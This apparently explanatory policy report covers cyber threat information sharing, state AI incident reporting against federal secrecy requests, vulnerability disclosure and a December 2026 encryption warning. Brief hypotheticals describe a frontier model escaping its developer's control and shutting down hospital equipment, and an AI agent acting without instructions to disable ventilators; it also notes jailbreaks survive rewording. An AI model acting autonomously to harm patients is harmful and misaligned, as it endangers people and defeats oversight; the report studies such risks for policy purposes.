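The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of an attack with each other and with the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as long as they protect classified information, according to the text on govinfo. Sharing is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Participating companies are protected from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, and the information they give the government is exempt from federal records requests.

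The act also requires the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the secretaries of defence and homeland security to write procedures for promptly sharing classified threat information. Under the U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*, recipients must have "appropriate security clearances". Sharing information with one recipient doesn't oblige an agency to share it with anyone else. If the NSA briefs a large utility in Ohio, for example, a smaller one in Kentucky can't demand the same briefing.

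Congress has let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse twice. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reports that the act first expired on 30 September 2025 and that Congress revived it on 12 November. It expired again on 30 January 2026 and returned on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February law applied retroactively, so it also covered the earlier gap. The latest deadline comes from a stopgap funding bill, which DiMolfetta (2026) covered in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

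A longer renewal of the information sharing law has wide support. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The administration's own cyber officials have also asked for a straightforward extension. The House version of the bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version doesn't. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is an opponent and wants the renewal to come with limits on how the government deals with social media companies.

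The lapses seem to have done less damage than the business groups' letter might suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would be a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary cybersecurity, because many of the companies that need to share information about AI are new to doing so.

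Daniel also thinks Congress should update the act's definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, though he said the existing wording could arguably cover much of what AI requires. Accidents would be harder to fit under that wording. If a model gives hospitals dangerous advice on drug doses and no attacker is involved, there may be no cyber threat to report under the act.

### When a federal agency asks for silence

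Suppose that in February 2027 a developer loses control of a frontier model, which shuts down equipment at an Illinois hospital and injures two patients. The NSA suspects a foreign intelligence service and asks the company to tell nobody for three weeks while the agency watches the attackers. The company's deadline for reporting the incident to Illinois is after three days. If the model also operates in New York, the deadline there falls at about the same time, and California's falls on day 15.

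**An informal request** from a federal official to stay quiet doesn't change any of these deadlines, because none of the three laws excuses a developer for complying with one. A developer that says nothing risks a fine of up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total, which is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to be fined. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, a developer may well decide that refusing the NSA would cost more.

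But the company can satisfy both. It can tell Illinois that its model shut down hospital equipment on a certain date and that two people were hurt. These facts come from its own records, and the report stays confidential. The company should tell the NSA beforehand and ask the state to limit who reads the report. If the NSA wants further precautions, it can call the state itself.

The 24-hour rule is easier to reconcile with the NSA's request. If more patients are in danger, the company must tell an "appropriate" authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A call to the FBI might be enough, and the state's emergency office could then remain unaware of the danger until the longer deadline.

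All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company could safely decline to comment, but if it told the public that a power cut was to blame, it would probably risk violating these bans.

California's law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the nondisclosure terms in an early-access agreement with the government forbid any mention of an incident, the company could argue that they cancel its duty to report in California. If the terms allow disclosures required by law, as many confidentiality agreements do, there is no conflict. No court has said what counts as a strict conflict. The exception is a weakness in the law, because a federal agency could use a contract the state has never seen to exempt a developer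 from the state's reporting rule.

Formal classification restricts only some of what the company can report. The government generally can't classify a company's own logs, so the company still has to report what those logs show. But it has to leave out anything it learned in a classified briefing, such as the name of the foreign intelligence service involved. Disclosing classified intelligence from intercepted communications is a federal crime, and valid federal law overrides state law.

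The difficult case is when the company learned of the incident only from the briefing. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the laws don't require those facts to be unclassified. The company would have a strong argument that federal law excuses it from reporting, but nobody has tested this in court. The agency could avoid the problem by briefing the governor or by giving the company a tear-line that it can send to the state.

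States have fought the federal government over intelligence secrets before. In 2006, after newspapers reported that telephone companies had given customers' records to the NSA, officials in several states began to investigate, and the Justice Department sued to stop them. A federal judge refused in 2007 to block the investigations outright, but in 2008 Congress passed a law that barred states from investigating communications providers' alleged help to intelligence agencies or forcing them to disclose it. The judge ruled for the federal government in 2009.

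It's unclear whether that law covers AI developers, though a company that carries users' messages might count as a communications provider. Even if the law applies, its ban concerns a company's help to an intelligence agency, so a state could still ask what a model did to a hospital. It might not be allowed to ask how the company helped the NSA afterwards.

California and Illinois forbid developers to make contracts that stop employees who handle safety incidents from telling the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Even if a chief executive agrees to keep an incident secret, one of these employees could still lawfully report the unclassified facts.

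The states could settle much of this by adding a formal way to request a delay in reporting. Federal rules already let a public company postpone telling investors about a serious cyberattack if the attorney general states in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. A state delay could be much shorter because the report is confidential anyway, and the state rule should require the federal agency to tell at least one state official about the incident.

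### What happened to election officials in 2016

In the summer of 2016, Russian hackers broke into Illinois's voter registration database and probed election systems in other states. On 18 August, the FBI sent states a technical alert that listed internet addresses to look for but didn't mention Russia. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that such warnings gave states no clear reason to treat this threat as more serious than any other.

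A Department of Homeland Security official told the Senate in June 2017 that by late September 2016 the department had determined that hackers had potentially targeted systems in 21 states. The department told the chief election officials in those states on 22 September 2017, more than ten months after the election. It said it had informed the owners of the affected systems earlier. In some states the owner was a technology department or a contractor, which hadn't told the people running the elections.

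The late notices also contained mistakes. California's secretary of state said the hackers had actually scanned the network of the state's technology department. An earlier conversation with that official might have corrected the error, but such conversations were difficult because few state election officials had clearances in 2016. In June 2017, a news site published an NSA report that a contractor had leaked, and some state election officials learned from it about an attempt to trick local election staff into revealing passwords.

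Homeland Security then offered clearances to each state's chief election official and up to two staff members, about 150 people. In March 2018 the department's secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, told the Senate that about 20 had received full clearances. The month before, the government had given election officials access to a classified briefing in Washington, which was quicker than granting full clearances. States also used federal money to set up a centre for sharing unclassified information about election threats.

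In May 2019, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, announced that hackers had entered election systems in two of the state's counties in 2016. The FBI had just told him which counties, but he could not name them because he had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The FBI considered the counties the victims and kept their identities confidential. In January 2020, it changed its policy to also notify a state's chief election official of attacks on local systems.

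The government responded much faster in the 2020 election. On 20 October, voters in several states received threatening emails that appeared to come from a far-right group. The next evening, the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI publicly blamed Iran. Nine days later, the FBI and CISA published technical details of how Iranian hackers had obtained voter data. Four years of practice had clearly helped, but it is unclear how much of the speed came from the new channels and how much from officials' fear of repeating 2016.

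Some of that progress has since been lost. The federal government stopped funding the election centre in 2025, and Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on staff and budget cuts. A state planning for AI incidents can't assume a federal channel will still exist in four years.

### The classified health meetings of 2020

On 11 March 2020 Reuters, citing four administration officials, reported that the White House had ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to treat high-level coronavirus meetings as classified. The officials said the department had held dozens of these meetings in a secure room since mid-January, on subjects such as quarantines, travel restrictions and how far the infection had spread. Staff without clearances, including some government experts, couldn't attend.

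John Ullyot, a spokesman for the National Security Council, replied that the council had insisted on "radical transparency" from the first day. He said all meetings of the president's coronavirus task force were unclassified, but didn't answer questions about the meetings at the health department. The department's statement didn't address those meetings either.

The account depends on anonymous sources, and the public record doesn't show which decisions would have been different if the excluded experts had attended. But if the sources were right, the government kept its own specialists out of discussions about quarantine, though they knew more about it than most of the people with clearances. It could have discussed any intelligence about China in a separate classified meeting and everything else with the specialists present.

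The same thing could easily happen at an AI task force led by an intelligence chief. If the task force discusses a failing medical model in a secure room because one agenda item comes from an intercept, the Food and Drug Administration's specialist in medical software may have to wait outside for the whole meeting.

### The case for telling fewer people

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If everyone who receives a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, and they act independently, the chance of a leak is about 1 per cent with ten recipients and 39 per cent with 500. Telling two people in each state's emergency office, utility commission and health department would mean 300 recipients.

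State networks are also easier to break into than the networks that carry classified intelligence. In June 2020, activists published about 269 gigabytes of files from more than 200 police agencies and fusion centres, after hackers broke into a web company the agencies used. The files were unclassified but included personal details and internal warnings. A foreign intelligence service looking for the NSA's notices about AI would probably target an agency like these first.

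The election case supports this argument less than one might expect. The NSA report that leaked in 2017 was off limits to nearly everyone in state government, but it still got out through a federal contractor with a Top Secret clearance. That doesn't prove that states are safer, since they had little chance to leak it.

Withholding the names of the 21 states also protected little after 7 October 2016, when the government publicly accused Russia of interfering in the election and said that most of the probing of state systems came from servers run by a Russian company. Calling each state's chief election official after that would have revealed almost nothing new to Russia, and it would have alerted the officials, a month before the vote, that the strange traffic in their logs was worth a closer look.

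## Weighing disclosure against operational security

An agency that knows something others could use can publish it, keep it secret, or do something in between, such as telling a few people, giving advice without explaining it, or waiting a day. To choose well, it has to estimate the harm each option would cause.

### What telling and silence can cost

Operational security means keeping an adversary from learning what the responders know, how they know it and what they will do next. Almost any useful warning reveals some of this. Withholding a warning also causes harm, mostly to people outside the agency.

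| Harm | What can happen | How it changes with time |
|---|---|---|
| **From telling:** losing a source | Attackers realise that someone is reading their messages | Falls if the agency finds a second way to learn the same facts |
| Alerting an intruder | The intruder deletes evidence or installs another way in | Falls sharply once defenders are ready to remove the intruder |
| Teaching an attack | Other criminals copy the method | Falls as users protect their systems |
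| Panic | Customers switch off healthy systems or rush to withdraw money | Falls once the agency has clear advice to give |
| **From silence:** unpatched systems | Attackers reach more victims | Rises every day, and faster if they automate the attack |
| Wrong diagnosis | Engineers retrain a model that needed only a better filter | Rises as people act on the mistake |
| Rumour | People follow unofficial advice, some of it bad | Rises once outsiders notice the attacks |
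| Lost trust | Victims learn that the agency knew and ignore its next warning | Rises with the length of the silence, and can last for years |

The case for disclosure usually grows stronger with time, because disclosing tends to do less harm and staying silent tends to do more. An agency can sensibly wait a few hours if it has a specific use for the time, such as preparing to lock an intruder out of every machine at once. Fear of panic is probably the weakest reason to wait, because sociologists who study disasters have found that mass panic is rare.

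Outsiders often notice an attack before anyone announces it. In September 2026, attackers were exploiting flaws in NetScaler, Citrix equipment that manages companies' network traffic. *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings* (Kapko, 2026) reports that customers had only unofficial warnings for a weekend, and that the official one came too late for some of them. The delay there was the vendor's, but an agency that holds back a warning can leave customers in the same position.

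### How the government decides whether to reveal software flaws

The U.S. government has a formal procedure for one version of this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which it uses to decide which zero-days to reveal. "Equities" here means agencies' interests in a matter. A zero-day is a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. A spy agency can use one to break into a foreign government's computers, but keeping it secret leaves Americans who run the same software exposed.

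The White House published the current charter on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that experts had been demanding more openness, especially after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA attack tools. The White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent* argued that the government needed to keep some capability against "extremely capable actors" whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered.

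Ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat. The process has six steps:

1. An agency that finds a new flaw, not yet publicly known, sends it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
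2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
4. If any object, the agencies have seven business days to settle the disagreement.
5. If they can't, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the manufacturer within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

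The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack would do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations. It also considers how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had kept the flaw secret.

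The charter favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding interest in using the flaw. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), some flaws were so dangerous that even the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the manufacturer. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

The main exception covers flaws subject to agreements with partners or involved in sensitive operations. An agency reports these to the board's chair without putting them through the normal review. A classified annual report to the congressional intelligence committees must include the number of excluded flaws, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, but the public doesn't see that number.

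ODNI's public *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of those disclosures came from reconsidering cases from earlier years, so the reviews sometimes change a decision. But the appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses. ODNI also couldn't say how many of the 39 flaws had been patched by manufacturers, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

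The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) governs the disclosure of flaws, but not of everything an agency knows about them. If the NSA found a weakness in the software running a model, the VEP's review board could decide whether to tell the developer. Other rules would govern whether to warn water utilities if the NSA intercepted a plan to use that weakness against them.

### Comparing the intelligence gained and lost

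One of those rules comes from the military. Before a cyber attack, planners carry out an intelligence gain and loss assessment, because damaging an enemy's network can also destroy the access an agency uses to spy on it. Analysts list the sources that depend on the network, judge what the enemy would infer from the attack, and estimate how long anything lost would take to replace. They compare the likely losses with what the attack would achieve, and the commander decides whether to go ahead.

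The same steps work for a warning. In the hypothetical AgentFerry case, analysts would ask what else the NSA learns from the officer's telephone calls and how long it would take to replace that source. They would then lower their estimate of the risk because the harmful code was in published files. Officials sometimes decide that even very sensitive intelligence is worth revealing, as they did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

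The government hasn't published a version of this procedure for warning civilians about AI incidents. In the military version, the commander makes the decision and the owner of the source only advises, a division of roles worth copying. If the NSA both assesses the loss and decides whether to warn, nobody is responsible for arguing for the people at risk.

### The duty to warn people in danger

The agencies have a stricter rule when lives are at stake. Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn* (July 2015, with no amendment shown in FAS's list of directives), requires an agency to warn the intended victim, or whoever protects them, when it has "credible and specific information" about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) explains that the duty extends to foreigners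 and to threats against institutions, businesses and places.

An agency can waive the duty if a warning would "unduly endanger" its staff, sources, methods or operations, or if the victim already knows about the specific threat. Other waivers cover people such as terrorists and drug traffickers, and those at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. But under the directive, agencies should resolve close cases in favour of warning, and can warn anonymously if nothing else would protect a source, according to Just Security's *Did the U.S. Fail Its “Duty to Warn” Jamal Khashoggi?*. An agency that cannot send a hospital an official notice may therefore still be able to call its security desk anonymously.

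The directive defines serious bodily injury as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. Some AI incidents are easy to classify under this definition, and others are difficult.

| What the agency learns | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Attackers will use a model to poison a named city's water next week | Yes, if the information is credible |
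| An AI agent, acting without human instructions, is preparing to shut down a hospital's ventilators | Probably, though the word "intentional" invites an argument about whether a model can intend anything |
| A faulty medical model is about to recommend fatal doses at a particular hospital | Probably not, because nobody is directing the harm at the patients |
| Attackers will use a model to steal a bank's files | No, because nobody faces physical injury |
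| A model can break a common form of encryption | No, because there is no specific victim or impending injury |

emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?*, a 2015 blog post, read the directive more broadly. It argued that the NSA had secretly treated threats to property as threats of bodily harm, so a company facing a major hack should receive a warning. The directive's own definition makes that hard to accept, since it mentions only injuries. Covering institutions doesn't change this either, because a bomb aimed at an office threatens the people inside.

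The directive's worst gap is that it doesn't cover accidents, such as a fatal dose caused by a faulty medical model. A patient about to receive that dose needs the warning whether or not anyone intended the harm, and an accident usually involves no foreign source to protect. The director of national intelligence could extend the directive to accidents.

Outsiders can't easily check whether intelligence agencies follow the duty-to-warn directive. In October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The Washington Post reported that US intelligence had intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him, but the State Department denied knowing in advance about his disappearance. The Knight Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists sued for records showing whether anyone had tried to warn him. According to the Knight Institute's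 *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, the two groups received about 20 documents on the directive, but the agencies would neither confirm nor deny having records about Khashoggi.

A December 2025 law requires agencies to tell the director of the FBI immediately when they warn an American inside the country under the directive, and the director must keep a record, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*. The records won't show when agencies decided not to give a warning, which an investigator would need to know after an AI incident.

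### A break-even calculation

For cases that Directive 191 doesn't settle, a simple rule can organise the argument. An agency should disclose when

*p* × *V* + *W* < *H*

where *p* is the chance that disclosure will cost the agency its source, *V* is the source's value, *W* is the harm the warning itself causes, and *H* is the harm it averts.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A foreign group is exploiting a flaw in a program that runs AI agents, and an informant has told the NSA. The informant is worth $200 million, including the value of future tips to the agency. A public warning today has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the informant, so the expected loss is $100 million. The warning would also cause $10 million of harm, because some customers would shut down healthy systems and other criminals would copy the attack. The total expected cost of a public warning is $110 million.

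A warning would prevent $20 million of damage a day, or $600 million if the attacks would otherwise continue for 30 days, so the agency clearly should warn people at some point.

Deciding when to disclose is harder. When weighing disclosure now against disclosure later, the agency should count only the harms that waiting would change. For example, a delay could give the NSA time to look for public evidence of the attack, so that its warning no longer points to the informant, and give the developer time to prepare a fix.

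| | Wait one day | Wait ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the source after the delay | 35% | 10% |
| Expected source loss avoided by waiting | $30 million | $80 million |
| Harm from the warning avoided by waiting | $2 million | $8 million |
| **Total saved by waiting** | **$32 million** | **$88 million** |
| **Damage a warning today would prevent** | **$20 million** | **$200 million** |
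| Better choice | Wait | Tell people today |

Delaying disclosure by one day is worth it, but delaying it by ten is a serious mistake, because the extra nine days would save $56 million and allow $180 million of damage.

Waiting another day postpones most of the $110 million cost of disclosure without removing it. An official who compares the full $110 million with the $20 million cost of one more day will repeat that mistake daily and keep waiting. Each extra day needs its own justification, such as a specific step that will make the source safer by the next day.

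Over a ten-day delay, the daily damage matters most, because it accumulates, while the agency can lose its source only once. The source would have to be worth $480 million, more than twice the estimate, for the delay to break even. If the damage grew by 20 per cent a day, the ten-day total would rise from $200 million to about $519 million. Over a one-day delay, the estimates about the source matter more, and the delay would not be worthwhile if the source were worth less than $120 million.

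Agencies can usually estimate the risk a disclosure poses to their sources better than the harm it would avert. They know their informants, what those informants have reported and how long it took to recruit them. The damage from withholding a warning falls on companies and patients they have never met, who may not know what caused it. An agency's staff will know if it loses a source after a warning, but perhaps nobody will know if a warning it never gave would have protected a hospital. An agency that doesn't learn how many of its disclosures led to a patch has little idea how much harm a disclosure averts.

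Developers and victims, by contrast, can count infected machines but don't know how valuable the intelligence source is, so they will tend to ask for more disclosure than is wise. It is probably best for the agency to estimate the intelligence that disclosure would lose and for someone else to estimate the damage to victims. CISA would be an obvious choice for the second estimate, but its position is weak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos, which other organisations were using to find flaws in their own networks. It may have gained access since.

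The rule works badly when people may die, because an official can change the result by assigning a different value to a life. In those cases it is better to start from the duty to warn and make the agency justify any exception.

### Two Windows flaws

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. After the Shadow Brokers got hold of it, the NSA alerted Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April.

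On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked their files and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States later blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, and the security company Flashpoint (2017) recalled both attacks as destructive.

WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the patch, or less if they ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely supported. Earlier disclosure would therefore not have saved everyone. But if the NSA had told Microsoft years earlier, Microsoft could have removed the flaw from later versions of Windows, and many vulnerable computers would have gone out of use before 2017. An agency that keeps a flaw secret has to consider the chance that someone will steal its tool for exploiting the flaw, as well as the chance that an adversary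 will find the flaw independently.

The NSA made the opposite choice when it told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates, which show who made a program or runs a website. An attacker could have used the flaw to make malicious software look like it came from a trusted company. Microsoft released a patch on 14 January 2020 and publicly credited the agency. CISA gave civilian federal agencies ten business days to install it. Researchers demonstrated working attacks within two days, so people did learn from the patch how to exploit the flaw, but no outbreak on WannaCry's scale followed.

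The public record doesn't show how long the NSA had known about the certificate flaw, or how useful it would have been for spying. EternalBlue may simply have been harder to give up. The 2020 case shows how little an agency can lose by disclosing a flaw it found by examining a product. The NSA gave up a possible tool, but there was no informant to expose, and there usually isn't one when it finds a weakness by testing an AI model.

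### How AI weaknesses differ from software flaws

Some of the VEP's reasoning applies to AI without much change. If an AI agent stores passwords in an unprotected file, the developer can fix the code and users can install the update. A jailbreak is harder to fix because it exploits what the model learned in training. The developer can add a filter or retrain the model, but a reworded version of the jailbreak may still work.

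People normally keep a flaw secret to give the manufacturer time to patch it. That reason is weaker when no patch is coming, because, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out, the secrecy then has no natural end. The experts whose discussions it describes agreed that AI weaknesses strain the normal process for handling flaws, but not on whether or how to change it. A sensible compromise is to publish the danger and the precautions, such as removing a model's access to email, while withholding the exact wording of a jailbreak.

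The VEP might not even cover a jailbreak. Its charter excludes the "misuse of available device features", and an official could argue that someone who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice is only misusing its ability to hold a conversation. Many companies are unclear on this too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 46 had clarified how to report AI weaknesses, and that most hadn't updated their policies to deal with them. An agency that wants to tell a small vendor about a jailbreak may first have to find someone there who considers it a security problem.

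AI also makes it more likely that somebody else will find a flaw the government is keeping secret. In 2017 the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw during a ten-day delay is less than 0.2 per cent. If AI tools instead found half of such flaws within a month, which is a hypothetical rate but no longer an absurd one, the chance over the same ten days would be about 21 per cent.

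Several developments suggest that independent discovery of the same flaws is becoming more likely. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures involving several companies at once, because people using AI are auditing the same basic code. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already discovered new flaws using Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. The developer can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies. Independent discovery also makes disclosure safer for the agency, because an adversary who reads a warning has less reason to suspect a spy.

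More discoveries don't necessarily make each flaw more dangerous. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers were no more or less likely to exploit flaws discovered with AI during the first half of 2026 than other flaws, as CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported. But the total matters because the VEP's board normally meets once a month. The VEP disclosed 39 flaws in a year, and AI tools could send it many times that number. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the increase. The obvious change would be to disclose routine flaws automatically and save the meetings for the few that an agency badly wants to keep secret.

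According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the June 2026 executive order doesn't solve this because it doesn't say how flaws found by AI should reach defenders. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that the government's promises for the federal clearinghouse, part of the Gold Eagle programme, were overblown, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first.

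AI's biggest advantage over ordinary software is that the owner can sometimes withdraw it. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone within minutes, so the agency has to tell only one company. But a hospital may depend on the model, and the attackers will notice that it has gone. The company could first try disabling one tool or blocking one group of accounts. None of these measures works for a model that people have downloaded, so users of those models need a warning most.

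### Telling some people, or telling them less

Delayed notice works best when the agency sets a deadline before the delay begins, because otherwise the people protecting the source will always have a reason to ask for another day. In the invented example, the NSA could wait 24 hours and agree to warn people sooner if the attackers hit another company or someone published the flaw. It could write the warning and get it approved while it waited.

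An agency can also tell only the people who can reduce the damage. It might start with the developer, then tell the companies hosting the system, then the hospitals and utilities that use it. The first recipients can often protect the rest by changing the product. But users who aren't told remain exposed without knowing it, and a small hospital is less likely to be told than a large bank, even if it needs the warning more.

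The third option is to tell people what to do without telling them why. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. He worked in secret for months with the main software companies, which released patches together on 8 July and urged everyone to install them. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference in August. Some experts doubted that the flaw was new or serious until he briefed them privately. On 21 July, after another researcher had guessed the details, a security company accidentally confirmed them.

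The plan gave defenders a useful head start of 13 days, though Kaminsky had wanted 29. Moussouris sees the same elements in the October 2026 disclosure of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. A team today should probably expect a shorter head start, because an attacker can ask an AI model to compare a program's old and new versions and work out what the patch fixed.

When an agency gives advice without reasons, it also asks people to trust that following the advice is worth the expense. That matters little for a free patch, but a hospital director told to shut down the hospital's AI agents for a week will want to know whether the danger justifies the cancelled appointments. Readers of the December 2026 warning about encryption faced this problem. An agency that can't give the reason can still say how urgent the step is, what it protects against, how confident the agency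 is and when it expects to explain more. It can also brief a few respected outsiders, as Kaminsky did, and let them say publicly whether they think the advice is sound.

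## The December 2026 warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged the owners of the US government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to new forms of encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in some of the encryption in use. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected encryption, although banks, hospitals and websites may depend on it too.

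Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The dangerous secret was the method of attack, which came from the companies' own research. As far as anyone has said, there was no attacker, and no informant or intercept to protect.

### The encryption at risk

Two computers that have never communicated before can use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. Each has a private key and shares a matching public key. The system is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

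RSA, one of the two main older methods, relies on very large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. The other, elliptic-curve cryptography, starts from an agreed point on a curve and "multiplies" it by a secret number to reach a second point. This is quick, but working backwards to the secret number takes an enormous number of steps. According to Ma (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*), these methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

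A large enough quantum computer could work backwards in both cases, but nobody has built one. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. These algorithms run on ordinary computers and rely on different mathematics. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The name "post-quantum" is confusing here because AI found the new weaknesses without a quantum computer. The standards should still help, because the companies say the mathematics behind them doesn't share the weaknesses.

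The NSA's guidance lists several kinds of algorithm for operators to look for, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. This list is the best public clue to what is affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that it covers the popular curves P-256 and Curve25519, which use numbers about 256 bits long, but not RSA. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, since nobody had announced a leap in quantum computing.

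Other evidence supports Valsorda's reading. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, and notes that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. But the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommended algorithms a decade ago, so leaving it out now is weak evidence of a new break. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each broad type. Valsorda is probably right, but neither the government nor the companies have confirmed it.

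Even if P-256 is "broken", attackers may not be able to read anyone's messages. Cryptographers use the word for any attack that takes fewer steps than a system's designers promised. The best published attacks on P-256 take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A hypothetical machine performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 11 trillion years to complete one. If an attack took only 2¹⁰⁰ steps, P-256 would be broken in the technical sense, but the machine would still take 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would take two weeks. The companies and the government haven't published the number of steps required, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closest.

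### From private reports to public warning

The government and the companies published their statements in December, but most of what is known about the preceding months comes from unnamed sources. The accounts include VandeHei's article in Axios and a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. int08h quotes a report about OpenAI from The Information, a technology news site.

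| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer onwards | The administration and the leading AI companies discuss encryption privately | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses and report them to the government | The companies' statement, which gives no dates |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source, Reuters |
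| November | Google brings its research almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources, Reuters |
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has told researchers to avoid mathematics that might break encryption | News report |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate results on lattices | Published research |
| 2 December | The NSA issues its notice and guidance. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issue a joint statement, and eight technology companies support the guidance | Published statements |
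| 3 December | NIST comments. The New York Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused research at the NSA's request | Published statement and news report |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | Published statement |
| 6 December | Axios reports the government's request for a pause. Reuters adds the pause at Google and describes proposed NSA rules | Unnamed sources |

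The accounts of the pauses differ slightly. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, while VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA shut the research down, but Reuters' evidence supports only a request.

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. His warning covered factoring, discrete logarithms (the family that includes the elliptic-curve problem), lattices and Boolean satisfiability, the general problem of determining whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

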